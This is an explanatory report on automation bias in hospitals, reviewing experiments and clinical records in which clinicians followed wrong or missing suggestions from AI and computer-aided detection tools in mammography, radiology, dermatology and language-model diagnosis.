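# Automation bias and patient safety when hospitals deploy AI diagnostic aids

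## What automation bias is and how a wrong AI suggestion reaches a patient

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, and researchers have since found it in radiologists, general practitioners and medical students. In hospitals the system is usually clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Much of the newer software uses AI models, which learn from large collections of past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. Even a tool that is usually right can harm patients, because clinicians sometimes follow its mistakes or miss something they would have noticed without it.

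### What the software puts in front of a clinician

Image analysis tools work on scans and video. In mammography (X-ray imaging of the breast), the software may mark a suspicious region or suggest a grade of suspicion. In colonoscopy, it marks possible polyps on the live video. The clinician can still see the image and examine the marked spot.

Deterioration and sepsis scores estimate the risk that a patient will get worse or has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A program computes the score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's record, and sends an alert when the score crosses a threshold. The nurse or doctor receives a number or a pop-up and has no single place to check whether it is right.

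Language-model assistants, such as those built on GPT-4, take a typed description of a case and return a written list of likely diagnoses, with reasons and next steps. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that checking such a conclusion takes much the same thinking as reaching it independently, whereas checking a marked region on a scan takes little effort. Sánchez also considers it plausible, though not directly tested, that fluent wording conveys more confidence than the answer deserves.

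### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system. Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, have long printed an automatic interpretation next to the trace. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted incorrect computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases. Some of the patients then received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

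An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist might pass over a small cancer because the software marked nothing, even though they would have spotted it unaided.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for omission and commission errors in the same experiment. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, and each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The faulty version of the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. Prescribing the dangerous medicine counted as an omission error and withholding the safe one as a commission error, so a commission error can mean not treating somebody. Students made more errors of both kinds with the faulty software than with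 no software, although the researchers had told them to check a drug reference built into the system.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea comes from work on cockpit automation in the 1990s, when airliners were getting computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed malfunctions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make either kind of error. They described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

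People also miss things without automation, so an omission error might be plain inattention. Skitka tested this on 80 students at a simplified flight simulator (*Automation*, a final report to NASA). Some worked with an aid that prompted them when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map; the others had only the instruments. The aid failed to give a prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

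The students underestimated the accuracy of the aid's instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. A buyer who looked only at these totals would have seen the improvement but missed the new errors that came with the aid. The participants were undergraduates using a joystick, so the rates do not carry over to hospitals, but comparing the same events with and without the aid is the right way to study the problem there too.

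In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped, and the field still uses both terms. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and on bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but they proposed a single model of both, centred on attention.

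Medical researchers took up the subject at about the same time. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, found that most studies of clinical decision support reported better overall performance, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors the software can introduce. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that the bias also occurs when people do a single task, typically a diagnostic one where checking the answer is hard. The prevailing view in human-factors research had been that it arises only when a person juggles several tasks, which would have made a radiologist reading one image at a time fairly safe. Lyell and Coiera cautioned that few studies had reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition.

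### Complacency, anchoring and disuse

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. Even without complacency, a clinician may consider a system's advice carefully and still give in to it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and at the end of a shift.

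Researchers draw the line between complacency and automation bias in different places. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Skitka counts both errors as automation bias, as do clinical papers such as Lyell and colleagues on prescribing and, more recently, van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. Covering both cases matters more than the choice of label, because a trial that inserts only false positives cannot measure how clinicians respond when the software misses a cancer.

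Anchoring is sticking to whatever opinion came first, from any source. Some apparent automation bias may just be anchoring or ordinary advice-taking. Sánchez describes an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. But a deployed model poses a different safety risk from a mistaken colleague, because it can repeat the same mistake on every similar patient, in front of every clinician who uses it. Anchoring can also lead a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis to dismiss a correct suggestion from the software.

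That last case is disuse. In the prescribing experiment, students overrode a correct alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of scenarios. The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. General scepticism does not achieve this, because a clinician who rejected half of all suggestions at random would make fewer commission errors but would also reject half of the good advice.

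### Why people defer to the software

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for automation bias, but Lyell and colleagues noted in 2017 that it was unclear which of them cause it, and under which circumstances.

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that it saves effort. Checking takes time, and a shortcut that gives the right answer most of the time is usually worth taking. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that fewer participants opened the relevant drug reference entries when they had faulty alerts than when they had no alerts. Spending less time on the reference was associated with more omission and commission errors. Checking less doesn't feel careless to the person doing it, either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites an experiment on difficult eye cases in which clinicians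 with a conversational AI felt more confident and less burdened, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

A second proposal is that people treat the system as an authority and hand over some of the responsibility for the decision. Skitka's students rated the aid below the instruments but followed it anyway, so deference apparently does not require a belief that the machine knows best, or at least not one that people will report. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), writing on complacency in health care, describe a study in which nearly half of clinicians' errors while using AI coincided with misleading advice, but the clinicians denied in interviews that it had misled them. Asking staff is therefore a poor way to find out whether they over-trust a tool.

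The third mechanism is attention. A mark on a scan draws the eye to one place, and a clinician may read a risk score instead of the chart behind it. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), whose gaze behaviour changed only when the AI prompts were incorrect. More troublingly, some participants in human-factors experiments consulted all the information they needed to expose a bad recommendation and still followed it, an effect that researchers call "looking but not seeing". An easy link to the evidence should help someone who skips checking to save effort, but it will do much less for someone who opens the evidence and fails to take it in.

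### One wrong suggestion, step by step

Suppose a 78-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after a fall. Her heart rhythm is normal, but she has a tremor that disturbs her electrocardiogram.

1. The software classifies the disturbed trace as atrial fibrillation. Errors like this can cluster in one hospital, because a model may meet patients or equipment unlike those it learned from, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that it may go on producing confident predictions when this happens. Running the tool on the hospital's own patients with its output hidden from clinicians could expose the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites, where a shift in the data meant that the decision threshold needed resetting.
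2. The words "atrial fibrillation" appear above the trace with no sign of doubt. A warning about signal quality could interrupt the sequence here, as could a display that holds back the interpretation until the doctor has entered one.
3. The doctor has six other patients waiting, reads the heading, glances at the trace and agrees. Skill at reading traces might prevent this, given enough time to use it, and so might a habit of looking at the trace before the heading.
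4. The diagnosis goes into the record. Colleagues now see a doctor's diagnosis, and nothing shows that it began as a software suggestion. A cardiologist who rereads the trace could correct it, and a record that kept the source of the diagnosis would give others a reason to ask.
5. The ward team prescribes a blood thinner, which lowers the risk of stroke in many people with atrial fibrillation and raises the risk of bleeding in anyone. The drug fits the recorded diagnosis, so the prescribing software raises no alert. A pharmacist who asks to see the evidence for the diagnosis could still stop it.
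6. The woman goes home, falls again and bleeds into her brain. A repeat electrocardiogram at a follow-up visit would have been the last chance to find the mistake.

The later checks in this sequence are weaker than they look on an organisation chart, because most of them start from the earlier decision. Even the colleague who rereads the trace is only partly independent if they also see the software's heading.

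An omission error is even harder to catch, because when the software wrongly marks nothing, there is no claim on the screen to question and no new treatment for a pharmacist to query. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine labels a case as normal.

### Why an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions

Manufacturers usually describe accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. How often the tool's results are right on a ward also depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition.

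Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before any independent evaluation. Sánchez cites an outside check that found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, with 12% of alerts correct. Those figures imply a prevalence of roughly 7%. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them and miss 44. It would also raise about 159 false alerts. A doctor can reasonably ignore most of these alerts, but will sometimes ignore a real one. Breast screening can encourage trust in the tool instead. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. When a tool marks nothing on an image, it will nearly always be right, so radiologists have few chances to learn when it is wrong.

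Both numbers describe standalone performance, the accuracy of the AI tested without a clinician. Patients depend on team performance, the accuracy of the final decisions clinicians make using the AI's output. Team performance also depends on how often clinicians accept the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong, which standalone tests don't measure. Two tools with identical sensitivity can perform very differently in use if one misses cases that any radiologist would catch and the other misses cases that radiologists also find hard.

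The accuracy of AI software alone does not determine how well clinicians perform with it, and the gap can be wide. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The model alone scored a median of 92%. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial did not measure why access to the model made so little difference. The researchers suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts and dismissed correct suggestions, so this may be a case of disuse more than of automation bias. In screening mammography and colonoscopy, by contrast, randomised trials have found that clinicians detect more with AI than without it.

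Clinician review of every output, the usual reassurance, protects patients only if the clinician has time to review, has some information that did not come from the tool, can tell a wrong output from a right one, and will overrule the tool when necessary. Any of these conditions may fail in a particular department. Janhonen and colleagues observe that vendors sell tools as decision support, while clinicians under pressure to work faster may use them as "decision substitution". They argue that if nobody could assess the basis of a recommendation in the time available, the hospital has substitution, however the product is labelled. Even a conscientious reviewer will miss some failures. Doctors saw the sepsis alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell that the model was missing two-thirds of cases.

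Human review of AI decisions may have mixed results. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres and replaced the second of two human readers with AI. The 8,732 cases that needed arbitration went to 22 readers, who followed their normal procedure. They overruled many of the AI's mistaken decisions to recall women for further tests, but also some recalls of women whose cancers were found later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

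## How clinicians decide when the AI is wrong: the experiments

Diagnostic software makes mistakes unpredictably, and often nobody notices them, so researchers who want to see how clinicians respond plant the mistakes themselves. They take cases with a known answer, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how often the clinicians also get those cases wrong. Several of the best-known experiments use no working AI. The researchers choose the advice, so they control when it is wrong.

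In a review of automation bias published in 2012, Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, bad advice would raise that to about 25. Lyell and Coiera later found large discrepancies in how studies reported the bias, so the 26% is more useful as evidence that the problem exists in medicine than as a guide to a particular tool's effect. Later experiments used image-reading tasks and produced much larger numbers, partly because they made a different comparison.

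### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor reviewed eight chest X-rays online, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Every doctor received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones, and the researchers randomly chose which cases had the inaccurate ones.

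Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points more accurate. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it had the AI label, but this had no visible effect on how much they relied on it.

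Gaube and colleagues also looked at how individual doctors handled the two bad suggestions. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both of those cases wrong, while 28% and 17% got both right. Two cases per doctor are too few to show that a hospital has a distinct group of gullible doctors whom it could find and retrain. Radiologists got about half of these cases wrong overall. If every radiologist had had the same even chance on each case, a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would follow bad advice.

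Wrong advice reduced accuracy especially on two X-rays that require checking behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss abnormalities. A doctor who doesn't think to check those places has no finding of their own to weigh against the advice. Doctors tended to feel less confident when they relied on inaccurate advice, so some of them had doubts they didn't act on.

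*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an even wider gap. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which served as a training set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

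When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3% and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. A department that tested its readers only on cases where the AI was right would have found them almost equally accurate, and would not have seen how differently they handled its mistakes. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high, which in a clinic could mean further tests for a healthy woman.

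The groups were small, averaging nine people each. A wrong grade also does not always lead to a wrong decision for the patient, because the two lowest grades for a completed examination both lead to routine screening. Still, even the very experienced readers graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong.

Neither experiment isolated omission errors. AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study that examined them. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also made fewer fixations on those cases and gazed at them for less time. This fits the idea that a missing mark changes where people look, before they judge the image.

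### Written cases and language models

Two obvious precautions are to train doctors in the weaknesses of AI and to let them choose when to consult it. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors with both precautions in place in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

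Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from short written descriptions, called vignettes. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The 22 doctors in the control group received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

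Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and doctors with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

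These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowers the score of a doctor who reads it. The group given flawed advice still received sound advice on three of the six vignettes. If the score averages all six, and sound advice helped both groups equally, the average loss on the flawed vignettes was closer to 28 points than 14. Some doctors may also never have seen a planted error, because only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

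In this trial, 20 hours of training and a free choice about using the tool were not enough to prevent the problem. Training may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did, because it included no untrained doctors for comparison.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested how clinicians respond when they learn of the AI's mistakes as they go along. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 vignettes. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and they gained or lost ten points.

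In a pilot study with a paid online panel, participants accepted 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of its correct ones, so they over-relied and under-relied on it in the same session. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series, even though they received feedback and more than half of the advice was wrong. Panel members reported their own profession, and most were nurses, who may not make such diagnoses at work. The researchers also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which makes the reported acceptance rate slightly too low.

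Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by their own ratings, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. Gaube's radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI but still relied on it. This is another reason not to judge reliance by asking people, though much of the research does so. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust explicitly, 41 did so mainly through participants' own ratings.

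### Experts who keep their own answer

In some experiments, clinicians do not give in easily to the AI. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 223 dermatologists in Germany with an average of 15 years' experience. Each judged 24 sets of skin lesion images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They first answered unaided, then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong in five of the 24 cases.

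The dermatologists hardly moved. The researchers measured this with the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who starts at 30, sees advice of 80 and ends at 35 has a weight of advice of 0.1. The average in the experiment was also about 0.1 for both correct and incorrect advice, although the small difference between the two was statistically significant.

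Because the first answers are on record, it is possible to count exactly how often the advice helped and how often it did harm. In 569 cases, a dermatologist started with the correct answer and then saw wrong advice. They abandoned the correct answer in 82 of these, or 14%. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, and in only 139 of these, or 10%, did they correct themselves. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%. (The paper prints a very large effect size, a Cohen's d of 4.5, for this gain. That appears to be a slip, since the reported test statistic implies about 0.2.)

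The AI was correct in 79% of cases, 14 points more than the dermatologists who used it. Disuse was far more common than automation bias. The dermatologists kept a wrong answer in 1,245 cases when the correct one was on the screen, and gave up a correct answer in 82. Counting cases this way gives every error equal weight, even though a patient can be seriously harmed when the AI leads a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis of melanoma.

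Several features of the experiment could explain the low reliance. The dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, whereas Gaube's participants saw it from the start. The dermatologists also knew that one suggestion in five would be wrong, while Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct ones. People who reported more trust in the system did rely on it more, but trust explained only about 6% of the variation. A pathology study found an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is also well below what one would expect from the mammography figures.

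Some of the larger effects in the literature may also come from people who have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI assistance from medicine and other fields. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave experts work that wasn't theirs, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. The few that gave experts a realistic task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also gave experts such tasks.

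This is a reasonable warning against applying results from online workers to consultants. But the 13 studies also differed in other ways, so counting them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Ziadeh and Knoche note that many of the studies with automation bias also used harder tasks, such as predicting a future outcome. Familiar work does not always protect experts, since radiologists reading mammograms or chest X-rays were much less accurate when the advice was wrong. It may protect people more when they form a view before seeing the advice, which Ziadeh and Knoche found to be associated with more appropriate use of AI.

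### What the gaps in accuracy measure

The fall "from 80% to 20%" in the mammography experiment compares inexperienced readers' accuracy when the AI's advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. It doesn't compare reading with and without AI, because nobody in the experiment read without it, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If these readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, good advice added 20 points and bad advice removed 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, good advice added 40 points and bad advice removed 20.

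The difficulty of the cases can also widen a gap like this. Küper's data include the dermatologists' answers before they saw the AI's advice, when they were right in 67% of the cases that would get correct advice and 51% of those that would get wrong advice. The researchers had picked the cases for wrong advice at random, and those lesions happened to be harder. After seeing the advice, the dermatologists were right in about 70% of the first set and 44% of the second, so the gap grew from 16 points to 26. Advice accounts for about ten points of the final gap, because accuracy rose by three points where the advice was correct and fell by seven where it was wrong.

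Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the wrong advice to cases for each doctor, so that hard and easy cases balanced out, and Qazi and colleagues by randomising the doctors. Neither study had a group working without advice, so neither shows whether doctors who got bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. That comparison matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool. The prescribing experiment and the flight-simulator study described earlier did include people working without the aid, and both found that the aid introduced errors that those people made less often or not at all. These results are firmer evidence of harm, even though the participants were students.

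### How far the results carry over to a hospital

Between a fifth and a half of the advice in these experiments was wrong. A good image-reading tool in a screening programme makes mistakes far less often, and the total harm depends on how often clinicians receive wrong advice as well as on how they respond to it. For example, the inexperienced mammography readers graded 79.7% correctly with right advice and 19.8% with wrong advice. If they always responded this way and 30% of suggestions were wrong, they would grade about 62% correctly overall, 18 points lower than if all the advice were right. If 5% were wrong, they would grade about 77% correctly, a drop of three points.

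High error rates are realistic for some tools. Only 12% of the alerts from the sepsis model described earlier were correct, so its users saw wrong advice more often than anyone in these experiments. But clinicians respond differently to a stream of false alerts than to a single plausible grade on a mammogram, so similar error rates alone don't justify applying results from one to the other.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from the ones a working model makes. Real models may fail on blurred images or unusual patients, where a clinician has some reason to be suspicious, or they may fail in ways that look absurd to a specialist. Researchers testing automation bias usually choose plausible errors. In Küper's experiment, the simulated AI showed confidence levels that the researchers had set at random within a fixed range. A real system might have shown lower confidence on the cases it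 got wrong, which the dermatologists could have used as a clue.

The experiments also involved no patients. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with 223 physicians, acknowledges that participants knew their diagnosis would not affect anyone's treatment, and that this may have changed how much they relied on the advice. Doctors might check less carefully when nothing is at stake, which would exaggerate the bias. They might also be more alert than usual, because volunteers for an experiment on AI advice can guess that some of it will be wrong.

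A similar objection applies to the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment. The radiologists learned from them to expect a reliable tool, but the tool was then wrong almost a third of the time, without warning. This set-up might partly explain the result. But a radiologist who uses a good screening tool for a year will see thousands of correct results before an important mistake, so ten cases could just as well be too few to build the trust that develops in practice.

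The main reply to the critics is that the experiments' artificial conditions make the clinician's job easier in some ways as well as harder in others. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six patients, Gaube's had eight X-rays to read, and neither group had a ward to run at the same time. A short online study also poorly reproduces the long periods of reliable AI performance, competing tasks and late shifts that *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* links to missed errors. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias appeared to rise with cognitive load, the mental effort that a decision demands. Frequent planted errors may also help participants, because noticing one reminds them to check the AI's next answer.

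According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of language-model support have used fixed text cases or structured tasks. A fixed case supplies the facts in advance, so a wrong suggestion can only affect how the doctor interprets them. In a real consultation, it could also affect which questions the doctor asks and which tests they order, so the doctor might never gather the evidence that would have exposed the mistake.

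There is some evidence that the problem also occurs in ordinary care. In the electrocardiogram study described earlier, which *Black Box Warning* cites, wrong diagnoses led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10% of cases. The clinicians erred less often than the inexperienced mammography readers, but they were treating real patients and had good reason to be careful.

The experiments are also compatible with the many studies in which AI helps, because an aid can improve average performance while introducing new errors, as with the flight-simulator aid. Strong and colleagues counted 121 of 140 studies with positive findings, on outcomes including accuracy, time saved and user acceptance. However, most of those 140 studies measured short-term performance on a task, and few measured effects on patients. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited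 designs, and does not establish how large the effects are or how long they last. The experiments give good reason to believe that wrong advice changes clinicians' decisions, but none of their percentages is a reliable forecast for a particular department.

### The experiments side by side

The effects in this table rest on different comparisons, so the largest number does not necessarily belong to the most dangerous tool.

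| Study | Users | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard and colleagues | Users of clinical decision support, across a review | Various | Varied | Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% |
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors | Diagnosing chest X-rays | 2 of 8 (25%) | Accuracy about 40 points (radiologists) and 38 points (others) lower with wrong advice than with right advice |
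| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Grading mammograms | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 correct suggestions | Correct grades with right and wrong advice: 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training | Diagnosing written cases, with optional advice | 3 of 6 (50%) in one group, no planted errors in the other | Score 14.0 points lower in the group with planted errors (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
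| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | Judging skin lesions, first alone and then with AI | 5 of 24 (21%) | Gave up 14% of correct first answers after wrong advice; corrected 10% of wrong first answers after right advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians | Accepting or rejecting recommendations for written cases | 11 of 21 (52%) | Accepted 50% of wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of correct ones |

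## What has happened in clinical use

In ordinary care, nobody knows what a clinician would have decided without the software, so it is hard to tell whether automation bias has harmed patients. The longest record comes from mammography. US clinics began using computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, well before today's AI tools existed. Researchers have compared readers and clinics with and without it.

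### Cancers that the software did not mark

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and Medicare was covering it by 2002. By 2008, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, US radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms. The labelling of one early product, ImageChecker, stated that it did not increase the potential for missed lesions when radiologists used it as directed.

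In a British trial of the detection software ImageChecker, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms twice, once with the software's marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to show how readers respond to such failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with more missed cancers, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004).

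Twenty readers from the trial looked at mammograms from 60 women, with the software's output. Thirty of the women had cancer, and for 20 of those the software had marked either nothing or only the wrong places. Nobody told the readers that the software would do worse than before. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without the software's output, and those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

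| Cancers, by what the software marked | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct place (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Wrong places only (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The gap is widest where the software marked nothing, which is what omission errors would produce. But readers with CAD also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That difference could be chance, or one group may have recalled women more readily than the other. The researchers could not randomise the readers because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. If the nine points reflect a general difference between the groups, the missing marks account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

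Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, even to experienced readers who knew where to look. Excluding those six cancers, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

ImageChecker put about two marks on the average case, so a mammogram with none stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers took the absence of marks as reassurance and searched less carefully, while others saw an abnormality and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The same reassurance seems to have helped healthy women, since readers with CAD correctly cleared 94% of the unmarked normal cases, compared with 88% for readers without it. Some readers seem not to have noticed how often the software failed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier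 trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

The medical news outlet Patient Care reported on a study that found a smaller effect in the same direction. When doctors used CAD, their sensitivity for cancers the software hadn't marked fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. Their sensitivity for cancers it had marked barely changed, from 82.7% to 83.1%.

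Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to the trial of 50 readers to see whether its average hid effects in opposite directions. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's ability by the same person's unaided results:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

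A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. With CAD, the 44 lower-scoring readers' sensitivity rose by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six best readers' sensitivity fell by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). This amounts to about 32 more correct decisions in the first group and 13 fewer in the second.

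The best readers' performance fell most here, whereas in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the most experienced readers coped best with wrong advice. The best readers' performance had more room to fall, because without CAD they found 40% of the difficult cancers, against 29% for the other readers.

The analysis was exploratory, and the fall among the best readers is based on about 90 decisions by six people. The researchers also chose the cut-off between the two groups after seeing where CAD seemed to help or hinder, which tends to exaggerate a difference. The evidence about which cancers the software missed is stronger. The software correctly marked most of the easy cancers but only about a quarter of the difficult ones, so it tended to miss the same cancers as the readers.

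### Why a widely bought product did not find more cancers

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community mammography clinics in the United States between 1998 and 2002, when computer-aided detection (CAD) was coming into use. Radiologists' overall accuracy was lower with CAD than without it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) gives the figures as 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. These are areas under the curve, which measure how well radiologists separate cancers from other cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A 2011 study found that CAD led radiologists to recall more healthy women without increasing sensitivity, and that the invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller or less advanced than those found without it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) also found no improvement when CAD was used with digital mammography.

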